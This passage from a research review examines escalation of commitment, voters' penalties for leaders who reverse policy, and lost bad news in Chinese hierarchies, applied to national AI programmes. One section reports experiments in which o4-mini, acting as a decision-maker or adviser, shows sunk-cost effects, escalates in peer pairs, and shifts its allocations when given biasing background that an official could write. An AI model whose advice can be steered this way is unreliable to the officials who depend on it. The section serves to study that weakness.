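*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled experiments on escalation in a meta-analysis. By then, researchers had proposed many causes besides responsibility, including money already spent and how close a project is to completion. Pooling gives a more precise average than any single experiment, but it can't make up for unpublished results. Repeating the original experiment with a large sample is a better check on Staw's specific claim.

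Failures to reproduce Staw's result date back decades. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran only the condition in which Staw's students had given the most money, to a failing division they had chosen themselves. They observed no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding after the bad news, and others split the money about equally. In a sample of 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation but that neither is necessary for it.

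In Economics and Business Review (2021), Michał Białek and two colleagues reported the most direct failure to replicate Staw's experiment. They gave his case in Polish translation to 425 people and kept the 365 who took a plausible amount of time over it. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. Having made the first choice themselves made no difference to how participants divided the $20 million. Participants put somewhat more into divisions that were doing well, the reverse of what Staw's students had done. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because bored participants would probably have split the money evenly and only 11% did.

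Białek and colleagues left out one step, in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing. They argued that the step was not part of the hypothesis and that writing a justification might affect what people remember. But if people escalate to defend themselves, writing a defence should make them escalate more. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that merely choosing a division does not cause escalation, but weaker evidence about people who have gone on record with their reasons, such as leaders who have endorsed a strategy in public.

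FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish experiment as a failed replication and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and they found no evidence in the first of their two experiments that the pattern was stable over time. If that holds more widely, a new decision-maker might start out detached from a programme but become attached after making a few decisions about it.

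Other results are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which used a preregistered analysis, found partial support for his claims about responsibility. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned the experiment to follow the standard protocols of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to a financial loss on an investment they had made themselves than to merely disappointing news or a loss on someone else's investment.

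Culture may matter too. Białek and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. One experiment is far too little evidence for claims about how Chinese and European officials differ, but it is a reason to be cautious about research done largely on Western students.

The experiments support a modest claim that being responsible for a losing decision can make people put more into it, probably when they face an actual loss and perhaps when they have defended the decision. Nobody has specified those conditions well enough to predict when this will happen. A gap as large as Staw's, a fifth of the whole budget, should not be assumed by default. The evidence for an effect of money already spent is more varied, but that effect also depends on the method. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same people honoured sunk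 costs in hypothetical scenarios and did the opposite when they had to act.

### What makes people stop

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three that worked best were making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance, and judging people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome.

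Making failure less threatening gives leaders less reason to gamble for resurrection, and judging them on their process gives them less need to persist to protect their reputations. With a minimum target, the decision-maker instead agrees to a standard before having anything to defend, for example that half of a network's servers must be in use by its third year. Nobody then has to argue for the consequence if the target is missed. In government, such a target is a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance that requires officials to review or stop a policy.

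A much lighter commitment may also help. In *Planning to Deliberate Thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people make an if-then plan to stop and think at a critical moment. The plan set no target and did not oblige them to quit. It reduced their tendency to stick with a failing choice in all three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two using a card game based on poker. A scheduled review of an AI programme is similar, but it can only help if the minister reads the results.

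The evidence for handing the decision to someone else is weaker. Staw and Jerry Ross recommended it to managers in 1987, along with telling those who had failed that their decision had been reasonable at the time. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested both ideas on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The firm helped write the case to make it feel familiar, but the decision was hypothetical.

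In the case, the company has authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million order. It has spent $60,000, and the order now looks likely to go to a competitor. The manager can stop and lose $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. The expected loss from continuing is $80,000, so stopping is better. Half of the managers read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Half also read that whoever authorised it had shown good judgement, while the rest read that the judgement had been poor and the result could be viewed as a disaster.

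| Who authorised the spending | Feedback on that decision | Managers who continued | Average chance of success they required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Good judgement | 21 of 31 | 29% |
| The manager | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 | 40% |

Overall, handing the project to a newcomer made little difference, since 45% of newcomers continued it, compared with 50% of the original managers. But newcomers were more likely to stop than managers who had been reassured, and less likely to stop than managers who had been blamed. The last column also shows, though Dunegan and colleagues did not remark on it, that the average chance of success newcomers required was very close to the break-even chance of 40%. By that standard, reassured managers were too willing to continue and blamed managers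 too willing to quit. But individual answers varied widely around these averages, and many newcomers took a bet with half the break-even chance of success.

Reassurance therefore had the opposite effect from the one Staw and Ross expected, and it also seems to contradict Simonson and Staw's result. One explanation is that telling people their judgement was good is different from telling them they won't suffer for a mistake. The reassured managers saw less risk in spending more, as if the praise were evidence about the order itself. The wording may also have contributed, because Dunegan and colleagues described the two options as money to save or earn back in one version and as money to lose in the other.

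Dunegan and colleagues concluded that firms should keep the original managers and present poor results harshly. That advice is risky for a government because officials who expect blame can hide the figures, whereas the managers in the experiment received accurate figures whatever happened. A harsh response might make ministers who know about a failure quicker to stop the programme, but it might also mean that fewer ministers find out. It would be safer to promise officials that they won't suffer for reporting failure, without telling them that the failing decision was sound.

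### Language models as decision-makers and advisers

A government might hope to avoid this by asking an AI model, since a model has no career to protect. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's case to o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, in 6,500 trials. Acting alone, the model did almost the opposite of what Staw's students had done.

| First choice made by | Division's results since | Staw's students | o4-mini |
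|---|---|---|---|
| The same decision-maker | Bad | $13 million | $4.7 million |
| Someone else | Bad | $9 million | $5.2 million |
| The same decision-maker | Good | $9 million | $14.4 million |
| Someone else | Good | $8 million | $14.2 million |

After bad results, the model gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself, even though the instructions said that its continued employment depended on sound judgement. It may have treated the task as a textbook exercise, because its training data probably included descriptions of Staw's famous experiment, along with the advice to ignore sunk costs.

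In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its "support", but they use the word both for agreeing with the vice-president and for favouring escalation. These meanings are opposites when the vice-president proposes a switch, so the overall figure of 26% support for escalation is unusable. They coincide when the vice-president proposes to reinvest, and in 500 such trials with a failing division, the model never supported reinvesting. But it also rejected 94% of proposals to reinvest in a recovering division, so it may have rejected the plan for some reason other than the division's failure.

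Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing division before deciding. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2% when the two were peers. Taken at face value, this is alarming for anyone who expects a committee of models to catch its members' mistakes.

The reported figures are inconsistent, however. Barkett and colleagues report that Consumer Products received an average of 46% of the money in the unequal pairs, 99% among peers and 49% overall. Because the two groups were almost the same size, the overall average should have been about 73%. They also ran no trials in which the division had recovered, so they can't rule out that peers simply agree to put the money in one place. The experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the 99.2%.

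In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive had stock options tied to that division, an insecure job, a divorce in progress and a child's college fees to pay. On average the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of trials it gave at least 60%. This may not be a bias, since someone whose wealth depends on a failing division has a selfish reason to fund it, much like a leader who continues a bad programme to stay in office. The model may also have been acting the part convincingly. Still, a few sentences of background changed its allocation substantially, and an official who wanted a favourable recommendation could write those sentences.

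Newer work has not settled the matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on a set of judgement biases that includes sunk cost. Biasing details moved the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over four kinds of bias. Instructions meant to reduce the bias lowered accuracy on these questions by 4.4 points. The models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5) are older than o4-mini, and all of them are far behind the frontier models of late 2026. Anyone planning to use a current model as an adviser would have to test that model in the role and with the background material it would be given.

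### From students to heads of government

The typical participant in the Polish replication spent about twelve minutes on the whole survey, including tests of arithmetic and reasoning. A head of government oversees a programme for years, has a finance ministry to check the figures and may lose office over the result. Some of these differences should reduce escalation and others should increase it, so we can't infer the size of the effect in a cabinet from its size in the laboratory.

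Experience does not seem to reliably prevent this mistake. The engineering managers knew their firm and its clients, and the case stated the odds, yet almost half of them took a bet they should have refused. The money was imaginary, which may have made them bolder, but ministers do not risk their own money either.

The experiments are most useful for testing whether responsibility alone makes people persist. Most participants had accurate information and no voters, contractors or foreign rivals to consider. In some experiments they still escalated, so a leader could do the same without any political reason. But the effect is so unreliable under these conditions that, when a programme runs ten years too long, it makes more sense to look first at the leader's incentives and the quality of the reports reaching the leader.

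Hardly any of this work involves a public commitment. Staw's students wrote their reasons on a questionnaire and had no public to judge them afterwards. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports three preregistered experiments, with 3,888 participants, on how observers judge people who escalate their commitment. Observers rated these people as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. This judgment had some basis, because the people who escalated also turned out to be more trustworthy. A leader who understands sunk costs could therefore still gain by refusing to stop, as long as voters judge persistence in the same way.

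## Survey experiments on leaders who back down

In research by Dorison and colleagues, observers trusted people who stuck with a losing course. If voters judge heads of government the same way, a leader who drops a public commitment will lose support even when dropping it is right. Researchers can't measure that loss from election results, because leaders who expect a large loss avoid making the promise or avoid breaking it. Political scientists have therefore run survey experiments in which they describe fictional leaders, vary what those leaders say and do, and ask members of the public whether they approve.

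### The standard experiment

Most of this work follows *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007). American respondents read that one country has invaded another. In one version, the president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to send troops if the attack continues, but it continues and he sends none. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in approval must come from the threat and its withdrawal. Tomz found a penalty of 16 percentage points. It appeared across a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had made a show of force as well as a verbal threat.

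In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues ran a fuller version of the experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They added one scenario in which the president carries out his threat and another in which he promises to stay out but then sends troops. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information.

| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval with new information |
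|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

When the president backed down without an explanation, approval was 22 points lower than for a president who had never made a threat. Part of that gap might come from people who disliked the threat itself, as the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016. They ran an experiment to separate the penalty for making a threat from the penalty for backing down, and concluded that the standard comparison may overstate how much people care about inconsistency.

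Levy and colleagues' figures also allow a rough separation of the effects of inconsistency and of making a threat. Presidents who kept their word averaged 52% approval and those who broke it averaged 35%, a difference of 17 points. Presidents who made a threat averaged 41% and those who promised to stay out averaged 46%, a difference of five points. By this estimate, inconsistency accounts for about 17 of the 22 points and the threat for the other five.

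The president's approval was 24 points lower after withdrawing the threat than after carrying it out, but the respondents never learned how the war went. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the approval lost by backing down with the approval lost by fighting, and they measured approval after every outcome, including war. The 53% in the table is approval for a president whose troops have just set out. A leader who continues a failing programme in its fourth year probably can't count on approval that high.

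### How much a good explanation helps

New information more than removed the penalty for backing down. It raised approval of the president who backed down from 29% to 65%, 14 points above approval of the president who never made a threat. In an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), 39% approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information and 33% approved of one who had stayed out from the start. That difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

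In Levy and colleagues' main survey, new intelligence suggested that fighting was not in the country's interest, and military experts agreed. A follow-up survey tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. This is good news for a government that wants to correct an AI policy, since new evidence is usually easier to find than expert consensus.

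However, nobody in the survey disputed the new information. In a real debate, the opposition might say the government had known all along, and contractors might produce experts who thought the programme was going well. So 65% is probably close to the best result a leader could hope for.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, describe a consistent finding that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who damage the country's credibility. They designed an experiment to test whether this still held for Donald Trump, because opinion about him was so polarised.

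### Politicians who change position at home

Most AI policy decisions are about money and regulation, so experiments on ordinary policy are a closer model than experiments on military threats. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling studied candidates who change position, and *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison 2016) reviews their work along with that of others. Voters tend to rate a candidate lower for switching, some because they preferred the old position and others because they take inconsistency as a sign that the candidate can't be trusted in future. Constituents hardly punish a politician's switch if nearly all of them favour the new position.

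Robison ran two experiments to test whether explaining a change of position reduces the penalty for it. In the first, 1,550 American adults read about a candidate's record on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. A candidate who had switched without giving a reason was rated 0.30 standard deviations lower than a consistent one, a fairly small effect relative to the spread of the ratings. Appealing to fairness cut the penalty by about half. Weighing the bill's good and bad effects barely reduced it, perhaps because the candidate gave people on each side an argument against the new position.

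The second experiment comes closest to a test on technology policy. Its 1,078 participants read about a member of Congress and a real patent reform bill, the TROL Act. Robison compared each version of the text with one that did not mention the member's record on the bill.

| What participants read | Change in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The member had switched and gave no reason | −0.40 |
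| The member had switched because of new information | −0.04 |
| The member had switched for reasons of conscience | −0.15 |
| Fact-checkers had cleared the member of switching | −0.28 |

Citing new information again removed almost all of the penalty. Participants never learned what the member's new position was, so the effect did not depend on their agreeing with it. Those who read this explanation still rated political motives, such as winning re-election, as more important to the switch than policy ones. So the explanation can work even on people who suspect that the real reason was political. It is therefore as useful to a leader who is dropping a sound policy because it has become unpopular as to one who is correcting a mistake.

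Leaders who never change position may still lose support, as the last row of the table shows. A member whom fact-checkers had cleared still lost most of what an actual switcher lost, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. But accusations do not always hurt. In an online experiment on immigration policy described in LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022), people marked down politicians who switched after taking office, but criticism of the switch by voters, the media or activists improved the politicians' ratings.

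Meijers and Dassonneville (2026), in *Who accepts party policy change?*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. A slight majority thought that parties should, in principle, be able to change their positions. People who were interested in politics or wanted experts to have more say were more accepting of change, while people with populist attitudes were less so. Those who objected tended to describe change as opportunism. A leader whose supporters distrust elites may therefore find it harder to justify a reversal by citing new information than the American averages suggest.

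Almost all of these experiments test a single reversal, but AI develops so quickly that a strategy may need several. In an experiment with 6,957 people in Flanders, *Way She Moves* found that people judged politicians more harshly for changing position frequently. Leaders' explanations might also become less convincing with each reversal, although Robison left the effect of the number of switches for later research.

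No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the public reacts when a leader reverses an AI policy. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Respondents could read about a president who promises to lead the world in AI and later cuts the programme, and the stated reason for the cut could vary between poor results, cost and a foreign rival.

### China's public and its elites

A government that doesn't face contested elections might still worry about public anger. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, which looks much like an audience cost. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carries out. Approval of restraint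 also rose when the government linked it to future success or reminded people of past injustices by foreigners.

Which excuse the government gives also matters. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader makes concessions. Approval rose above the baseline for concessions when the leader did any of the following:

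- promised economic sanctions instead of force
- described China as a peaceful nation
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Public approval fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

If AI policy works the same way, a Chinese leader could cut a chip programme more safely by saying the money would do more for development elsewhere than by appearing to give in to American pressure. Public US demands to abandon the programme would make this harder. But the experiment was about territory, where any concession goes directly to a rival. Few people would see a smaller subsidy for data centres as a concession to a rival unless someone described it as a defeat.

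Economic disputes are a closer comparison. A research summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes an experiment that Kai Quek and John Koo ran during the US-China trade war. They found that certain ways of presenting a retreat as a win reduced the public backlash against the Chinese government. But when the American side used the same language about its own retreat, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort. The same problem could arise if both governments wanted to slow an AI race and each told its own public that it had won.

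People in an authoritarian state may hide their real opinions in surveys, which could make the penalties look smaller than they are. A bigger problem is that citizens' disapproval does not remove a Chinese leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that in many autocracies the elite around the leader is the audience that matters. Its members can punish a leader if they can plot without being caught and if their own careers would survive the leader's fall.

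Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership met both conditions in 1964. He did not control the secret police, and nearly all the top officials kept their positions after they removed him. Saddam Hussein controlled Iraq's intelligence services and filled high offices with relatives and loyalists. In her analysis of military disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling resolve than most autocracies, though they did better than regimes built around one person.

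By this logic, a leader who has concentrated power can abandon an AI plan more freely than one who shares power with a politburo, the small committee at the top of a communist party. But officials also have more reason to hide the plan's failure from a leader with concentrated power, who may therefore take longer to learn that a change is needed.

### Do leaders really get trapped?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that the public disapproval measured in surveys matters much outside them. They searched the history of international crises since 1945 for evidence that the public had punished leaders for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders avoid clear threats. They leave the time, place or response vague so that they can later claim that the threat did not apply or that some milder action fulfilled it.

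Snyder and Borghard also argued that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the government had said only that it would act, so it could still choose a blockade or closer surveillance. Kennedy feared punishment at home for doing nothing, but 70% of Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba and would probably have blamed him for weakness even if he had never issued a warning. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

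Defenders of the theory reply that punishment should be rare if audience costs are high, because leaders who fear punishment will make only threats that they intend to carry out. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes back down, and historians can see what happens to them. The defenders' argument is also hard to test, because few leaders would be punished whether audience costs were large or nonexistent.

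The later experiment by Levy and colleagues is a better test of whether the public wants only toughness. Approval was 12 points lower for a president who promised to stay out and then sent troops than for one who threatened to send troops and did. Both sent troops, so a preference for toughness alone would not explain the gap. People seemed to care about consistency for its own sake, at least when they had just read both statements one after the other. Snyder and Borghard had already objected that surveys make an inconsistency much more obvious than news coverage usually does.

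The survey experiments and the histories are compatible. Voters probably punish a leader for breaking a commitment if they notice and hear no good excuse, but leaders are good at avoiding that situation. The histories are the better guide to how often leaders get trapped, although they cover only threats during crises, not commitments made well in advance, such as AI strategies.

If vagueness protects leaders, abandoning a goal such as "dominance" should do them less political damage than abandoning a dated target such as China's 1 trillion RMB by 2030. But a vague goal may still raise hopes. *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, by Acharya and Grillo, presents a model in which voters judge a leader against what they had come to expect, so a bold announcement can make a later retreat more disappointing.

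### Programmes that fail slowly

Respondents in the standard experiment know exactly when the president broke his word, but a technology programme rarely has a clear moment when a promise is broken. A national computing network might open two years late with a third of its servers idle, and the ministry might still call it a success. If the government then moves the deadline or lets the budget shrink, many voters won't notice that it has backed down.

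In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006), citizens punish leaders for policies they would reject if they knew as much as the government does. They have to learn what the government knows from politicians, who have reasons to distort the truth, and from news reports, which may be inaccurate or biased. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum 2010) adds that without a free press the public cannot reliably find out whether a policy has succeeded. Where the press is weak, a leader can correct a programme quietly, but can also continue a bad one without anyone objecting.

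An open reversal is harder to explain when the evidence is disputed. In the surveys, the president received new information that supported one conclusion, but reports on an AI programme will usually support several. If a minister announces that the network has failed, he or she may have to argue with the companies that built it, and the opposition can ask why the same figures did not matter a year earlier.

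A 22-point fall in approval of how a president handled one crisis does not mean that the chance of re-election falls by 22 points. Voters also judge a government on prices, schools and everything else it has done, and most will have forgotten the original speech by the time an AI programme is in trouble. For most AI programmes, the public's reaction to a well-explained correction is probably a weaker obstacle than leaders fear. But leaders act on the penalty they expect, so that fear can still stop a correction.

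## Data on how bad news is lost in authoritarian hierarchies

Public opinion can only affect a leader's decision once the leader knows that a programme is failing, and the leader may never find out. Information distortion, meaning the loss or falsification of bad news as reports pass up a hierarchy, is hard to measure because a successful lie looks like an honest report. Some researchers therefore compare official figures with others that are harder to fake. Others study disasters whose true scale came out later, and two political scientists used leaked emails from a Chinese local government.

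### Checking growth figures against electricity and light

According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from March 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and instead judged the economy of Liaoning province by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge for freight by weight and banks charge interest on loans, so both have a financial reason to record those amounts correctly.

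Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, quotes the cable and turns Li's method into a statistical test. For each Chinese province, he subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. A gap can have innocent causes, since offices use less power than steelworks. But there is no obvious innocent reason for it to widen in years when a province gets a new party secretary or governor, which is when officials have most to gain from looking successful.

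Wallace found that it widened. In data on 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, for the same growth in electricity use, reported growth was about one percentage point higher in those years. Quarterly data on electricity production gave estimates of 1.2 to 1.6 points. That is enough to turn a middling province growing at 10% into one of the country's top performers.

Most of the annual estimates are significant only at the 10% level, so they would be weak evidence without the quarterly ones. The gap remained when Wallace allowed for growth in services and construction, which makes it less likely that officials had boosted the real economy in ways that use little power. Officials can also manipulate electricity and fuel figures, and even figures that are hard to fake may become less reliable once officials' careers depend on them. Around 2000, officials under-reported coal use because Beijing had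 ordered small mines to close.

Satellites allow a similar check across countries, because places become brighter at night as their economies grow. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared night lights with reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing the study, gives the example of a government that reports 2.7% growth when the true rate is 2%. After ten years, that country would appear to have grown by 31% when it had grown by 22%.

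The 35% figure depends on light and growth having the same relationship in autocracies and democracies. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found that this relationship varies substantially between countries. Regan (2025) describes faults in the satellite data, including sensors that could not measure the brightest places and light that seemed to spill into neighbouring areas. These problems would explain Martinez's result only if they differed systematically between autocracies and democracies. Martinez also found a bigger gap where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker checks, as one would expect if the exaggeration were deliberate. The conclusion that autocracies exaggerate growth more than democracies do is therefore safer than the 35% figure.

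Neither study shows that the country's leaders believed the figures. A government can publish false growth rates to impress its citizens while keeping more accurate ones for itself. Wallace's provincial results come closer to showing distortion within the hierarchy, because provincial officials report to the people who decide whether to promote them. But the provinces' GDP figures add up to more than the national total that Beijing publishes, and Wallace thinks senior officials know that some of the growth is fictional. They may reward it anyway, as a sign that an official understands the system.

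Officials can also mislead without inventing numbers. In October 2011, the American embassy's air monitor in Beijing read "beyond index" while the city described the air as "slightly polluted". The city was measuring particles of a different size and had moved its monitoring stations to cleaner suburbs. Wallace adds that Chinese pollution data had improved by 2013.

### The Great Leap Forward

The most destructive known case of false reporting began in 1958, when Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward. He meant to industrialise China within a few years by merging farms into huge communes and moving millions of peasants into steelmaking and construction. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and newspapers printed impossible yields. At the end of the year, the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost double that of 1957, but later official statistics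 put it at 200 million.

Because the false figures showed plenty of grain, communes let their members eat freely in the new canteens, and planners cut the area sown with grain by about 9% the following year. The 1959 harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, but the state took 67 million, or about 40% of it, compared with a quarter in 1957. It sold some of this grain back to the countryside, but far too little. Wallace describes central officials who believed the reports and took their normal percentage of the reported harvest. If the normal share is 25% and the reported harvest is twice the real one, the state takes half of what the farmers have grown.

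The leadership had a chance to stop the campaign in the summer of 1959. Mao already knew that many of the figures were false and had told local officials that spring to ignore unrealistic targets. When party leaders met at Lushan in July, most expected to moderate the campaign. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter that praised the campaign's achievements but criticised its exaggeration and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism".

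Mao had Peng's letter copied for everyone at the meeting and then attacked it. The party condemned Peng and three others as an anti-party clique, and Peng lost his post. In the purge that followed, the party branded more than three million members and officials as right-wing opportunists. It also renewed the campaign. Officials now had good reason to report surpluses instead of shortages. Deaths peaked in 1960, and Beijing did not order a general retreat until that November, sixteen months after Peng's letter. Wallace puts the death toll at about 30 million.

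False reports help to explain the mistakes of 1958, but not the whole disaster. By July 1959 a senior colleague had told Mao in writing what was wrong, and Mao's response prolonged the famine and made later reports less accurate. Better information in 1959 might have changed little unless he had also been willing to act on it.

### Why some provinces starved more than others

The campaign was national, but death rates varied enormously between provinces. Researchers have used these differences to test explanations for the famine.

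James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed part of the variation between provinces to the ambition of leaders who stood to gain from pleasing Beijing. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were only alternates and could still gain a great deal from promotion. Provinces run by alternates handed over about three percentage points more of their grain than those run by full members, and their excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher.

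In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that China still produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation, and that more people died in the areas that produced more food per person. They blamed a procurement system that took a larger share from productive areas and could not adjust when harvests fell.

To see how such a system can produce this pattern, suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain to feed themselves. The government expects one to produce 200 and the other 120, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests are then 15% smaller than expected.

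| | Expected harvest | Quota | Actual harvest | Grain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive region | 200 | 100 | 170 | 70 |
| Poor region | 120 | 20 | 102 | 82 |

The two regions together grow 272 units and need only 200, yet both go hungry, and the productive region suffers more. This happens without anyone in the example lying, because the government fixes its quotas in advance and doesn't change them. Meng and her colleagues estimated that this inflexibility caused roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths.

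Ziying Fan, Wei Xiong and Li-An Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, base their explanation mainly on the false reports. If they are right, honest reporting would have saved many lives. If Kung and Chen are right, Beijing would also have had to change what it rewarded, and if Meng and her colleagues are right, it needed quotas that could change with the harvest.

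These explanations can all be partly right. A government that can't trust this year's reports has a reason to base its quotas on past harvests, so the quotas adjust slowly when a harvest fails. Ambition can explain why two provinces with similar harvests had different death rates. The famine is an extreme case, because Mao's government had no satellites and few independent ways to check a harvest.

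### What one prefecture left out of its reports

Chinese leaders today have far more information, including millions of complaints that citizens post online. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) examined how many of these complaints officials pass on. They used a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda department of one prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. The department's job includes monitoring public opinion and reporting it to the province.

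Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them to the province. Whether it sent a complaint on depended heavily on who was accused.

| Target of the complaint | Complaints recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture itself | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
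| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Prefecture leaders had "ties" to a county if at least two of them had been born or worked there. The department reported police torture and illegal land sales in one county, for example, but withheld similar accusations of beatings and misused health insurance money in another.

Even after Pan and Chen allowed for differences such as how much a complaint mattered and whether it came from someone with direct experience, complaints about the prefecture itself were about 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province. The evidence of protection for connected counties is weaker, with a gap of 11 points that is significant only at the 10% level. The department was also less likely to pass on complaints that affected groups of people and more likely to pass on those with a positive tone, so the province received a milder picture overall.

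The earlier hypothetical example assumed that officials at each level passed on bad news 80% of the time. The prefecture's department passed on accusations against its own leaders less than half as often as accusations against unconnected counties. This suggests that much more bad news can be lost at a single level than the example assumed, at least when the news is about the people sending it. One prefecture is a small sample, though, and provincial leaders could have heard the same things by telephone. In a random sample of 54 prefectures, 83% had a similar pattern of career incentives, so this one was probably not unusual.

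Anyone in the provincial government could have found many of the missing complaints by searching online. Only 16% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture could censor. The province seems to have relied on the prefecture to monitor online complaints. The department could leave complaints out without reporting anything false, and Pan and Chen think this made punishment less likely than it would be for inventing figures.

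### Central policies that fit local conditions badly

Local officials also know things that no complaint would mention, such as whether their city suits a particular industry. Luo, Wang and Yang studied what happens to this knowledge when the central government makes more of the decisions in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025). They traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million Chinese government documents and recorded whether each began locally or in Beijing, and where it spread.

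Before 2013, the central government had started or taken up about 30% of an average prefecture's policies. By 2020 the share had risen to 42%. Local versions of these policies also became much more like the central text. Career incentives seem to have driven the change. Until 2012, officials whose new ideas spread were more likely to be promoted. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who were quick to adopt central policies became more likely to be promoted.

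To measure how well an industrial policy suited a place, Luo and colleagues looked at where businesses had invested during the decade before it began. If 6% of a city's investment had gone into carmaking, compared with 3% nationally, the city scored two for cars. A second score measured whether the industry's main suppliers were already nearby. On average, top-down industrial policies scored 18% to 22% lower than local ones. The gap was the same for policies that paid subsidies, so it is not only due to officials copying central documents without acting on them. In one case of poor fit, central directives after 2013 pushed wind power into Hunan and Hubei, provinces with weak wind and too few transmission lines, which led to "ghost wind farms".

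When an industrial policy began in a place one standard deviation better suited to it, industrial output rose 29% more by the investment measure and 8% more by the supplier measure.

Centralisation also had a benefit. Local leaders had been reluctant to copy good ideas from rivals for the same promotion, but this reluctance disappeared after 2013. Luo and colleagues estimated both the gains and the losses from centralisation, using the more conservative investment measure.

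| Yearly effect of centralisation since 2013 | Cost of poorer fit | Benefit of less rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output (RMB) | 580 billion | 121 billion |
| Exports (RMB) | 437 billion | 91 billion |
| Patent filings | 10,486 | 2,194 |

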